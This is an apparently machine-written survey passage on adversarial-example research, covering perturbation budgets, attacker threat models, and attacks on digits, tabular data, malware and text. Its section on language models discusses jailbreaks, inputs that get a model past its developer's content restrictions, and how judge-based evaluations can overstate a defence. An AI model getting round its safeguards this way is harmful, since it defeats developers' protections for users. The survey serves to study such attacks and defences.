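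L-infinity does well in this comparison because the noise covers the whole image. A single white dot in a black corner also doesn't change the label, but its L-infinity size is 1, more than the distance between the closest 4 and 9. Its L0 size is also 1, the smallest possible for any change. Goodfellow accepts that L0 and L1 do better on other examples and says that he mainly wants to discourage L2. He says the right choice depends on the application, and that for malware detection he would want to consider changes to a program that preserve what it does.

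The gap of 0.76 also needs careful interpretation, because it is measured only between digits in the data. Most images between a 4 and a 9 are not in the data, and the label changes somewhere among them.

### Altered digits that the model reads as before

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for these images. Ordinary attacks exploit a model that is too sensitive, since its output changes while the true label stays the same. They looked for the opposite failure, in which a change within the budget gives the image a different true label but the model's output stays the same. They call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. (Freiesleben's definition excludes these images because it requires the output to change, even though the model is wrong about them.)

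The method never consults the model under attack. Given an 8, the L0 version works as follows:

1. Take every training digit with a different label and make copies of it, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%.
2. Pick the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3.
3. Mark the pixels whose brightness differs by more than half the full range, and group them into clusters.
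4. Apply each combination of clusters to the 8. Some of the clusters remove the strokes that make it an 8, while others only tidy its outline.
5. Score the resulting images with a generative model that estimates how likely each one is as an example of its class, and choose a candidate.

Choosing among combinations of clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The L-infinity version is simpler because it moves each pixel towards the target digit by up to the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

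Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Images | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0 attack | 55% |
| L-infinity attack, budget 0.3 | 21% |
| L-infinity, budget 0.3, made by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity attack, budget 0.4 | 37% |
| L-infinity, budget 0.4, made by hand | 88% |

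The successful L0 changes altered 25.9 pixels on average, fewer than the roughly 35 that Sharif and colleagues needed when they edited digits by hand. Even at the usual L-infinity budget for digits, 0.3, the assumption that the label stays the same fails for about a fifth of the images. Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9 are 0.76 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can reach the midpoint from either one.

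Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on only the images that people now labeled differently. The table gives the share of these images on which each model's output matched the new label.

| Model | L0 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained on L-infinity attacks of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained on L2 attacks of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
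| Binary-ABS, a defence by Schott and colleagues | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended model did best in every column, although it was also wrong about most of the images at 0.3. The samples are small, and some of these changes fall outside the budget the defence was designed for. But Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a series of models on attacks of increasing size. The larger the attacks in training, the less often a model's labels for the altered digits matched people's.

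A model by Huan Zhang and colleagues is mathematically guaranteed to output the original label for 87% of test digits under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On all 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, including those that people still read as the original digit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its output matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade alterations, it matched them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the output stays the same on images whose correct label has changed.

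### Why enlarging the radius trades one error for another

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the distance and the true labels. They call a distance *aligned* if every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. Under any other distance, some input is closer to an input with a different label than to one with the same label.

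Suppose the closest image with a different label is at distance 3 from a photograph, and a shifted copy with the same label is at distance 5. A model that is robust up to a radius of 2 may still misclassify the shifted copy. Raising the radius to 6 covers the copy but forces the model to give the photograph's label to the image at distance 3, which is wrong. Any radius large enough to include the copy also includes that image, so no radius requires the model to label both correctly.

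However, only the radius that is too large makes an error certain. With it, the model must get the closer image wrong, whereas with the small radius the model may still get the shifted copy right.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance, which would be the obvious remedy, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, one labelled example per class is enough to classify any input that belongs to one of the classes, because the closest example always has the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if we set the distance between two inputs to 0 when their labels match and 1 when they differ. This 0-or-1 distance would not help find a *small* change, since every change that keeps the label has a size of zero.

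Training on a budget that is too large doesn't ruin a model's accuracy on ordinary test images, and Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain why. The true label is the sign of feature A, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. Feature B is +1 or −1 and has almost nothing to do with the label in general, but its sign nearly always matches the label in the tidy data that researchers collect. If they match 99% of the time, a model that uses only B is right on 99% of the data, and no L-infinity change smaller than 1 can alter its output. The model therefore scores 99% on a robustness test with a budget of 0.99, even though a change of just over 0.5 to A can flip the true label without changing the model's output.

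Digits appear to contain features like B. For example, the number of bright pixels should have little to do with whether an image shows an 8, but in the standard data set it predicts 8s fairly well, and changes of 0.4 do not destroy the pattern. Training on rotated and shifted digits should make such features less useful, and it brought models' predictions closer to the labels people gave. But the models that were also trained on large L-infinity attacks still did worse than an undefended model.

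### A measure that depends on direction and on the input

An Lp norm gives a change the same size whichever image it is applied to, and the same size again if every sign is reversed. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure without either property, which they call projected displacement (PD) threat. They call a direction *unsafe* at a given image if moving far enough along it changes the true label. For a change v to an image x, the exact threat is

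threat(x, v) = the largest value of max(v·u, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u

Each u has length 1, so v·u is how far the change v moves the image in direction u. g(x, u) is how far the image can go in that direction before the label changes. If the label changes after 10 units in one direction, a change that moves the image 4 units that way has a threat of at least 0.4. Every change with a threat of at most 1 provably keeps the true label, though some changes with a threat above 1 may also keep it.

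Nobody can calculate the exact threat without already knowing the true label of every possible image, which is the difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues identified. The practical version uses labelled training data instead. For every class it stores 50 images, chosen to represent the class. The unsafe directions at x are those that lead to each stored image z with a different label, and g is half the distance to z. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, that gives 49,950 directions for each image. The threat in the direction of one stored image is then

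2 · v·(z − x) / ‖z − x‖₂², or 0 if this is negative

Moving x all the way to z has a threat of 2 in that direction, moving it halfway has a threat of 1, and moving it sideways or away from z has a threat of 0. The formula also implies that the total threat is at most 1 exactly when the changed image is at least as close to x, in L2 distance, as to any stored image with another label. The measure therefore still depends on L2, but it compares distances instead of capping one.

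This can fail in the same cases as L2. Suppose the original is the black and white striped picture from the discussion of shifts, and the stored images with another label include a plain grey one. Shifting the stripes by one pixel then has a threat of 4, twice that of replacing the whole picture with grey.

Muthukumar and colleagues tested PD threat on ImageNet. For safe changes, they applied each of 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise, snow and compression at various strengths, to 5,000 images. For unsafe changes, they used the difference between two images with different labels. Under L-infinity, any budget small enough to exclude the unsafe changes also excluded many safe ones. In one picture of rose hips, for example, noise, motion blur and stronger colours each changed some pixel value by 240/255 but left the fruit recognisable. Under PD threat, a single threshold could exclude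 the unsafe changes and include most of the corruptions. PD threat did about as well as DreamSim, a perceptual metric trained on a large set of human similarity judgments, without needing such judgments. The corruptions left out were mainly severe weather effects and severe digital changes, such as altered contrast, to which both measures gave high values.

The test is easier than it sounds, because every unsafe change replaced the whole picture with another one, and none was a small edit that alters the label, such as painting over an object. The good result for noise also follows largely from the geometry. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and in a space with that many dimensions a random change is almost at right angles to any given direction. Random noise as long as the distance between two pictures would typically have a threat of only about 0.005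 in the direction of the second picture.

A PD threat threshold of 1, which lets an image move halfway to its target, may also allow changes that alter the label. If a digit and its target are pure black and white, moving every differing pixel by 0.4 takes the image 40% of the way, which is a threat of 0.8 in that direction. Among the digits altered by 0.4 in the study by Tramèr and colleagues, people read 37% of those altered automatically and 88% of those altered by hand as a different digit. However, nobody appears to have measured the PD threat of those digits.

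Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six published ImageNet models against changes limited by both L-infinity and PD threat. The most robust model classified 32% of images correctly, up from 25% under the L-infinity limit of 16/255 alone. The least robust rose from 4% to 17% and overtook one of the others. These increases are weak evidence that the PD limit removes unsafe changes, because any extra limit leaves the attacker fewer options. In their notation, the PD limit is also 16/255, about a sixteenth of the theorem's threshold of 1. The attack searched only for L-infinity changes, which were then moved inside the PD limit. They note that an attack designed for PD threat would probably lower the accuracies.

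The measure can use more knowledge about the task. One version counts only changes to the part of the image that shows the object. Another adjusts the threat according to how similar the classes are, so mistaking a foxhound for a fire engine counts as a worse failure than mistaking it for a wolfhound. Neither version changed the accuracy of any of the six models by more than one percentage point.

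### The case for keeping small budgets

Most of these objections apply to budgets large enough to change the true label. If a budget is so small that every change within it keeps the true label, a different output is a mistake under any view of similarity. A model's accuracy under a richer measure that permits those changes and others can only be equal or lower, because the same mistakes still count. If changes too faint to see reduce a model's accuracy to zero, we can therefore conclude that it is unreliable without a theory of how images resemble each other.

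At the usual budgets, the assumption is more plausible for photographs than for digits. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in one ImageNet picture with a pineapple and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry, the changes had L2 sizes of 19 and 22, far above the usual budget of 3. However, some defences for CIFAR-10 have aimed to resist L-infinity changes of 32/255, four times the usual budget, and Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of that size turn one class into another. A fixed budget also has to suit the most fragile image in the data, such as one with a small object that a few pixels could cover.

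Small Lp budgets are also easy to work with. Muthukumar and colleagues, who want to replace them, list the advantages: the norm is the same for every task and quick to calculate, and an attacker who exceeds the budget can move back to the nearest permitted change in one simple step. PD threat keeps some of this convenience because its permitted set is convex. With DreamSim, attackers can only approximate that step, and doing so takes much more computation. Researchers have also used the simple shape of an Lp budget to prove that a model's output is constant throughout it.

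A model's success within the budget is much harder to interpret. Goodfellow had hoped for a simple method that would do well within the budget and also on inputs that are harder to test. Instead, the best results in 2018 came from training directly on the budget, and they did not extend beyond it. He describes the budget as a "toy game" for basic research, not a model of real attacks. Every certificate he knew of was also specific to one norm.

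Training a model on a small budget can make it worse on larger changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained on L-infinity changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended model did on digits altered by 0.3 or 0.4. A small budget is therefore safer as a test the model should pass than as its training goal.

### Would a better metric remove adversarial examples?

Freiesleben argues that the search returns misclassified inputs more often for images than for loan applications because real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a model is unreliable almost everywhere else. Training images from different classes are far apart, so a close input with a different output probably lies in an unreliable region. He thinks poorly justified distances contribute to this, because a small Lp change can break the connections between pixels that real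 images have. He considers it an empirical question whether a better distance would produce fewer adversarial examples.

One option is to measure distance between the features in a network's later layers, which may correspond to properties of objects. Freiesleben considers this promising but has two doubts. First, some of these features respond to several unrelated things, like the unit that responds to both cats and cars, so a distance based on them may be no better justified than a distance between pixels. Second, many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any well-justified distance should be small for those images, and the search will still find them.

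The second point holds even for the ideal distance. Suppose a model classifies one image of a 3 correctly but misclassifies another. Under an aligned distance, the misclassified 3 is closer to the first image than any image with a different true label, so the closest input with a different output is one that the model misclassifies. The search would therefore return a genuine counterfactual only if the model made no mistakes on the class.

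The results for PD threat are consistent with this. Even with the extra limit, the most robust of the six models failed on 68% of images. The true figure may be higher because the attack did not search for PD changes directly.

Freiesleben explains his doubt by citing Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that training data contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change to the input can reverse. People do not use these patterns, but a model that does is relying on real information in the data. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to other causes, such as the nearly linear behaviour of networks or decision boundaries that run at a slant close to the data, and Freiesleben calls the question of their cause extremely controversial. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial examples result from what the model has learned. A better distance metric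 could then change which mistakes a search finds first, but removing the mistakes would require a model that relies on the features people use.

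## What a change costs an attacker

Researchers who set a perturbation budget assume that an attacker starts from a given input and has some reason to stay close to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers fit that description. They argue that researchers should begin with a realistic threat model, including whether the defender can adapt to earlier attacks, and derive any limit on the change from it.

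### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they can submit:

| Setting | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise that has to get past a camera and a guard |
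| Content-constrained input | Anything with a certain content or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

An attacker streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, and tries to evade a machine-learning system that looks for copies of the original broadcast. The viewers want the attacker to succeed, so they gladly accept a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Such changes can alter almost every pixel, which makes them very large under any Lp norm, but the attacker loses very little by making them. Gilmer and colleagues report that pirates already use these methods.

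In other cases the people who see the input are neutral or, like the guard, are trying to catch the attacker. They would notice or object to different things in each case. Only the first two settings start from a given input. A spammer who designs an advertisement from scratch has no original to stay close to, so there is no distance to limit.

As of July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had looked for but not found a compelling example of a real product, service or system whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change. A less noticeable change often helps, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone detects it. But if an invisible change fails, the attacker can try a visible one or start from a different input.

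They also examined other researchers' examples. The most common was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Knocking the sign over is easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Another example was a driver who alters a number plate to avoid fines from traffic cameras. If a camera misread the plate, a person would just check the photograph, so the driver would do better to hide the plate from people as well.

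Well over fifty papers on defences nevertheless used the same rules, in which the attacker is given a randomly chosen input and must keep any change within an Lp budget. Even if some attackers did need to hide every change, an Lp budget would be a poor limit, because tests with human viewers show that Lp norms measure visibility badly.

An Lp budget also leaves out changes that matter in the other settings. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit model that had held up well against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They altered only the background of each image, which left the digit readable, and the model got every image wrong. A budget large enough to allow these changes would also allow changes that turn one digit into another.

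An attacker can even change nothing and hope that the model gets the input wrong. Many defences make this more likely because they raise the error rate on unaltered inputs, as L2 training did in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on the 2018 paper about how much such errors matter. He thinks it matters more whether an attacker can easily find an error and repeat it, and that the right balance between accuracy and robustness depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model is better than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

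### Features that an expert would check

Tables of personal or financial data seem to be a case in which an attacker does have to hide the change, because an expert may read the application. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider a loan applicant who gives false information. They assume that an expert looks hard at a few important features, such as income, and pays little attention to others, such as the number of pets. They therefore multiply each change by the importance of its feature before taking the norm:

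size of the change = (Σ (aₖ · |vₖ|)^p)^(1/p)

Here vₖ is the change to feature k, and aₖ is the feature's importance, measured by the strength of its correlation with the outcome instead of by an expert's opinion. The weights are scaled so that the weight vector has a fixed length. With these weights, a large change to an unimportant feature can count as small. A correlation has no units, unlike a median absolute deviation, so these weights do not cancel the units of salary, and the features still need a common scale.

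Ballet and colleagues used the L2 version. If the model's score is linear, the smallest change that flips the decision under this version alters each feature in proportion to wₖ/aₖ², where wₖ is the model's weight on the feature and aₖ is the feature's importance. If salary has an importance of 0.5, pets have an importance of 0.05, and the model gives both the same weight, the search changes the number of pets a hundred times as much as the salary. In effect, it favors features that the model relies on more than their correlation with the outcome would justify.

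Ballet and colleagues tested this on four sets of credit data against DeepFool, which minimises plain L2 distance. Their method succeeded for 86% to 97% of applications, and DeepFool for nearly all of them. On average, their method's changes were 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's in plain L2 but 20% to 60% smaller by the weighted measure. The smaller weighted size is weak evidence that the changes are imperceptible, because a method that minimises a distance should do well on that distance, and no experts looked at the applications. On the Australian credit data, the average weighted change was also about four times the distance from an applicant to the nearest other applicant.

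The expert in this example never sees the truthful application, so by Gilmer and colleagues' definitions the false one has to be non-suspicious rather than indistinguishable from an original. The weights are better understood as estimates of the risk that somebody checks an entry, and a norm describes that risk poorly. A bank that compares every salary with a payslip will catch a lie of €100 as surely as a lie of €10,000, but the weighted norm of the second lie is a hundred times larger.

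*Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) rejects the argument that attackers should change only the less important features. It points out that for most tables, only an expert in the subject could judge whether a change is imperceptible. For web pages, it proposes the simpler test of whether a change to the source code leaves the visible page the same.

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) argues that people notice altered values in a table more easily than altered pixels. The researchers it reviews approach imperceptibility in different ways, and some use knowledge of the subject. Chernikova and Oprea, for instance, turn facts about network traffic into constraints, so that the search returns only traffic that could exist.

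### Cost and gain in place of distance

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, doubt that imperceptibility is the right requirement for tabular data. Suppose a fraud detector looks at the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether changing the amount from $200 to $201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, counts as imperceptible. Imperceptibility may not matter anyway, since a fraudster who gets a payment through by changing $200 to $2,000 has still succeeded.

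An alternative to input distance is c(x, x′), the attacker's cost of turning x into x′. The cost must be zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise. Unlike a semi-metric, it can differ depending on the direction of the change. It can also be measured in dollars, which puts changes to categorical and numerical features on the same scale.

Attackers also care about what they earn. If a successful attack brings a gain of g, and the attacker wants a profit of at least τ (tau), the attack is worthwhile when

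g − c(x, x′) ≥ τ, or equivalently c(x, x′) ≤ g − τ

The budget is now different for each input, because a more valuable fraud justifies a more expensive disguise.

In an invented example, a fraudster would gain €300 from a payment that the bank's model blocks. Any of three changes would get the payment through. As before, a change of category has an L1 size of 2, and the bank records account age in years.

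| Change | L1 distance | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different type of phone | 2 | €350 | −€50 |
| An account that is three years older | 3 | €60 | €240 |
| A different type of card and a different e-mail provider | 4 | €20 | €280 |

Using a different phone is the nearest evasion, but it costs more than the fraud earns. If the bank trained its model to resist L1 changes of up to 2, it would block only this unprofitable evasion and leave the two profitable ones open. A fraudster who wants at least €250 profit from each attempt can spend up to €50, which is enough only for the change of card and e-mail provider. If the payment were worth €1,000, the limit would be €750 and all three changes would be worthwhile.

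Kireev and colleagues found a similar effect in data on about 3,400 Twitter accounts, where the attacker wants the model to classify a bot as a person. The table shows the share of correctly classified accounts or payments for which their attack succeeded, averaged over three types of model. Each data set has its own two budgets because prices differ between the data sets.

| Data | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Cost no higher than the gain | No limit |
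|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts (budgets 1,000 and 10,000) | 80% | 85% | 22% | 87% |
| Card payments (budgets 10 and 30) | 45% | 57% | 56% | 68% |

With a fixed budget of 1,000, four-fifths of the Twitter accounts would appear to be at risk, although most of the attacks would lose money. For card payments, however, a budget of 30 gives nearly the same result as comparing the attacker's gains with the costs. In the card-payment test, the average attack on one neural network made a profit of $125.

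The choice of budget also affects defences. On a third data set, about home loans, training a model against attackers with a fixed budget gave little protection against attackers who seek a profit, and at one setting it raised their profit. Training with a budget that rose with the attacker's gain helped against both kinds of attacker. Such training was unnecessary for the Twitter data, because a model that ignored every feature an attacker could change was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a model that used them all.

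The bank has to estimate these costs, which it knows less about than the fraudster does. Kireev and colleagues note that a lower limit is enough, because a model that resists attackers with low costs also resists those with higher ones. But in their tests, attackers could still make large profits when their budget was seriously underestimated. The bank also has to update its estimate when prices fall. It can include the risk of getting caught as an expected loss to the attacker, which accounts for the expert in Ballet and colleagues' work. Kireev and colleagues treat the importance-weighted distance as a special case of their cost.

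They also drop the requirement that the true label stay the same. Any input the attacker can produce within the budget counts if it changes the model's decision. This is sensible for fraud, but in the loan case cost alone can't distinguish an applicant who hides her debts from one who pays them off. Both may spend money to get a different decision, and only the true label shows which one deceived the bank.

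### Small changes that match no working program

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can produce the changed input. This is nearly always possible with photographs, because anyone can set each pixel separately, but it often isn't with software. A malware detector first turns a program into a list of features, such as the permissions it asks for and the system functions it calls. A search of this list may find a very small change that fools the detector, but there may be no program with the resulting list.

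*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the *feature space*, which contains lists of features, from the *problem space*, which contains programs. φ(z) is the list for program z. φ generally can't be inverted, because several programs can share one list and many lists belong to no program. It also has no gradient that an attacker could use to choose which lines of code to edit.

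A changed program has to meet four kinds of requirement:

- The attacker must be able to make the change with the tools available, for example by adding code but not removing any.
- The program must still do what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run a set of tests on both.
- The program must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
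- The change must survive ordinary processing, such as a tool that deletes code that never runs.

Meeting these requirements usually alters other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If δ is the change from the search and η (eta) is the change from side effects, the finished program's feature list is x + δ + η. An attacker generally can't calculate η in advance, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs.

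The side effects can undo the attack. Suppose a detector blocks every program with a score of at least 0, and a program scores 2. Calling a certain calendar function subtracts 3, so changing that one entry in the feature vector lowers the score to −1, enough to evade the detector. But a real program that calls the function also needs a permission and a library, which together add 1.5. Its score is therefore 0.5, and the detector still blocks it.

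Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real programs requires a successful change in feature space, but that such a change is not enough by itself. It is enough if the attacker can also give the features any permitted values through changes that meet all four requirements. They note that this is possible for images but generally not for software.

An attacker may therefore be unable to make a small change in feature space but able to make a large one easily. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would take a random malicious program and limit themselves to changing a few of the features on the defender's list. Attackers can rewrite as much code as they like if the program still does its job, and the number of altered features matters to them only if it affects detection. For software, then, a model's accuracy within an L0 budget can mislead, because the budget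 includes changes that nobody can make and leaves out changes that attackers make routinely.

### Three ways to measure a change to a text

No change to a text is invisible in the way a faint change to a photograph can be, so researchers have used three main kinds of measure instead.

**Edit distance** counts the characters an attacker would have to insert, delete or replace. It suits attacks that rely on misspellings, but it is a poor measure of changes in meaning. "The drug is now approved" and "The drug is not approved" differ by one character but have opposite meanings, while replacing "drug" with "medicine" takes seven edits and barely changes the meaning.

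**Word substitution** measures count the replaced words or limit how far each new word may be from the old one. Researchers measure that distance with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" also occur in similar contexts, so some attacks use embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.

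**Sentence embeddings** represent a whole sentence or passage as a vector. A paraphrase can have a vector close to the original's even when the two share few words, but the embeddings are learned and only approximate human judgments of meaning.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) build on Gilmer and colleagues' settings and list four requirements an altered text may have to meet: preserved meaning, correct grammar, a small edit distance and an unsuspicious appearance. Which ones apply depends on the attacker. A student who wants to fool a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. People who read an illegally shared document know that someone has altered it and don't mind, like the viewers of the pirated boxing match. An edit that keeps the meaning can still change the true label. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare-era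 English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the right answer.

Morris and colleagues then checked two well-known attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Human judges rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the standard of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set. In one of TextFooler's results, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered film reviews identified 69% correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

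Morris and colleagues ran further studies to find out what would satisfy people, and raised the similarity thresholds. TextFooler had accepted any replacement word with a similarity of at least 0.5. The new version required 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and it rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. The table shows the results before and after these changes.

| Reviews | Rating for preserved meaning | Attack success |
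|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

Most of the apparent weakness of these models came from altered texts that people did not accept as having the same meaning as the originals. Removing the word threshold had the largest effect, raising the attack success rate across five data sets to between 53% and 87%. Removing the sentence threshold raised it only to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar check made almost no difference.

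The thresholds had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but the rate was higher because TextFooler accepted worse synonyms. Under identical requirements, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded slightly more often, with 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict thresholds and 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose ones.

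In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy tested nine attacks that replace words. They asked 378 people to read reviews and say whether each was positive or negative. The readers gave the original label to 72% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the changes altered people's understanding of the other 28%, but the readers also disagreed with the original label for 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

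Readers gave the original label only 55% of the time for two of the nine attacks, which is close to guessing. They gave it 86% of the time for TextFooler, which was not significantly different from unaltered texts. Morris and colleagues' judges had not agreed that TextFooler preserved the meaning, but the two results are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. An attacker who only needs readers to see the same opinion has more freedom to change the text than one who needs to deliver a precise message.

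Readers also recognised 60% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. That would matter for fake news or a phishing e-mail, which has to persuade its reader. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical wherever people read the text. However, they tested only reviews. They also told participants beforehand that a program might have replaced some words, so ordinary readers may be less suspicious.

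### Language models and the missing original

Researchers can argue about how far an altered image or review is from the original, but an attack on a general-purpose language model often has no original to compare with. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses jailbreaks to explain this difference. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent.

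An image classifier's correct output depends on its input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, "dog" is the correct label, so researchers needed to limit how much the attacker could change the picture to make sure it still showed a cat. A language model's developer wants it never to produce certain content, whatever the user types. That requirement doesn't depend on any starting text, so there is no reason to measure distance from one. Researchers who attack language models almost always let the attacker submit any input, and some also let the attacker alter the model itself.

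Without a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, a successful attack is hard to define. If a user supplies a harmful passage and asks a model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness. There is also no formal definition of "harmful". With an Lp budget, a computer can measure the change and compare the output with the true label. For jailbreaks, researchers often use another language model to judge the output. These judges are less reliable than people, and some count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one.

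A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. If a developer filters a model's outputs with the same judge that researchers use to evaluate them, the defence gets a perfect score by definition, even if harmful outputs that the judge misses get through. Evaluating a counterfactual method with the same flawed distance it minimises creates the same problem.

Results are also hard to compare over time, because companies update their models without announcing it. If attacks succeed less often, the model may have become more robust, or the company may only have blocked the attacks that researchers reported.

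Rando and colleagues call robustness within an Lp budget a necessary condition for security but not a sufficient one. They don't claim that these budgets described real attacks, but credit them with letting researchers compare methods. Whether such robustness is necessary depends on what attackers can produce. The claim is reasonable for photographs, since anyone can make the small changes, but Pierazzi and colleagues' work shows that it can fail for software.

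Rando and colleagues consider the view that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. Researchers could set artificial limits for language models too, such as a fixed number of added words or a bounded change to a sentence, but most have chosen to study attackers without such limits. Rando and colleagues also argue that it remains hard to define what a model must never produce, because people can express the same harmful knowledge in many ways or split it into harmless-looking parts. This is their answer to the view that jailbreaks are a simpler problem because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't have to be right about every input.

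They propose that papers should state whether they aim at real security or scientific understanding. A paper about real security can be valuable without a precise definition of the problem if the possible harm is clear and immediate. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should choose a narrow problem with a formal definition, as the Lp budget once provided, so that others can check whether a new method is better. They admit that even the Lp problem remains unsolved after a decade.

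The 2026 version of the paper, for ICML, has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The wording of the abstract also changed. In the 2025 version, another decade of work "may fail" to produce meaningful progress, and in the new one the work "may be failing" to do so. Gilmer and colleagues had objected that researchers' precise measurements of robustness had little to do with real attackers. For language models the attackers are more realistic, but researchers have lost much of their ability to measure whether defences against them are improving.

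## Plausible and achievable changes in counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation always has an original to stay close to, the person's actual circumstances, while a jailbreak may not. It is hard to decide which changes to those circumstances count as small. Lewis's 1973 theory of counterfactuals raised the same problem because it relied on a closest possible world.

### What makes a world close

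In 1979 Lewis set out what makes one world similar to another. As Freiesleben summarises it, close worlds share the same laws of nature, without widespread and varied violations, and their facts match for as long as possible. Particular facts can differ without making the worlds much less alike. In 1983 Lewis admitted that similarity remained underspecified.

A norm, by contrast, adds up differences in particular facts, such as a salary or a number of open loans, and ignores laws of nature. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a search that recommends that a loan applicant become younger and better educated. Under L1, becoming two years younger counts as much as becoming two years older. Lewis would consider a world in which people grow younger remote, however little else differed.

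Lewis wanted his theory to explain causation. Roughly, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Freiesleben thinks this dependence gives counterfactual explanations their force, and this is his main reason for requiring the closest input. A more distant input shows only that a set of changes is enough for approval, not that each change is necessary. In the earlier loan example, the change of gender was unnecessary.

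Under L1 or L2, the applicant could not undo any single change in the closest approved input, keeping the others, and still be approved. If she could, the result would be an approved input even closer to her original one. The same is true of every input tied for closest.

Freiesleben adds that anyone who accepts a more distant input either passes over a better explanation or admits that the distance metric does not capture what matters. Researchers who want plausible counterfactuals generally admit the latter.

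### Closest inputs that no person could match

The closest input may describe a person who could not exist. Xu and Wu mention a medical counterfactual that requires a patient's height to change by three metres.

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, distinguish implausible changes from unachievable ones. A life insurance applicant with a severe disability might be advised to do more sport, which describes a person unlike anyone in the data. A low-skilled mortgage applicant might be advised to double her salary. Plenty of people earn that much, but she would first have to gain skills.

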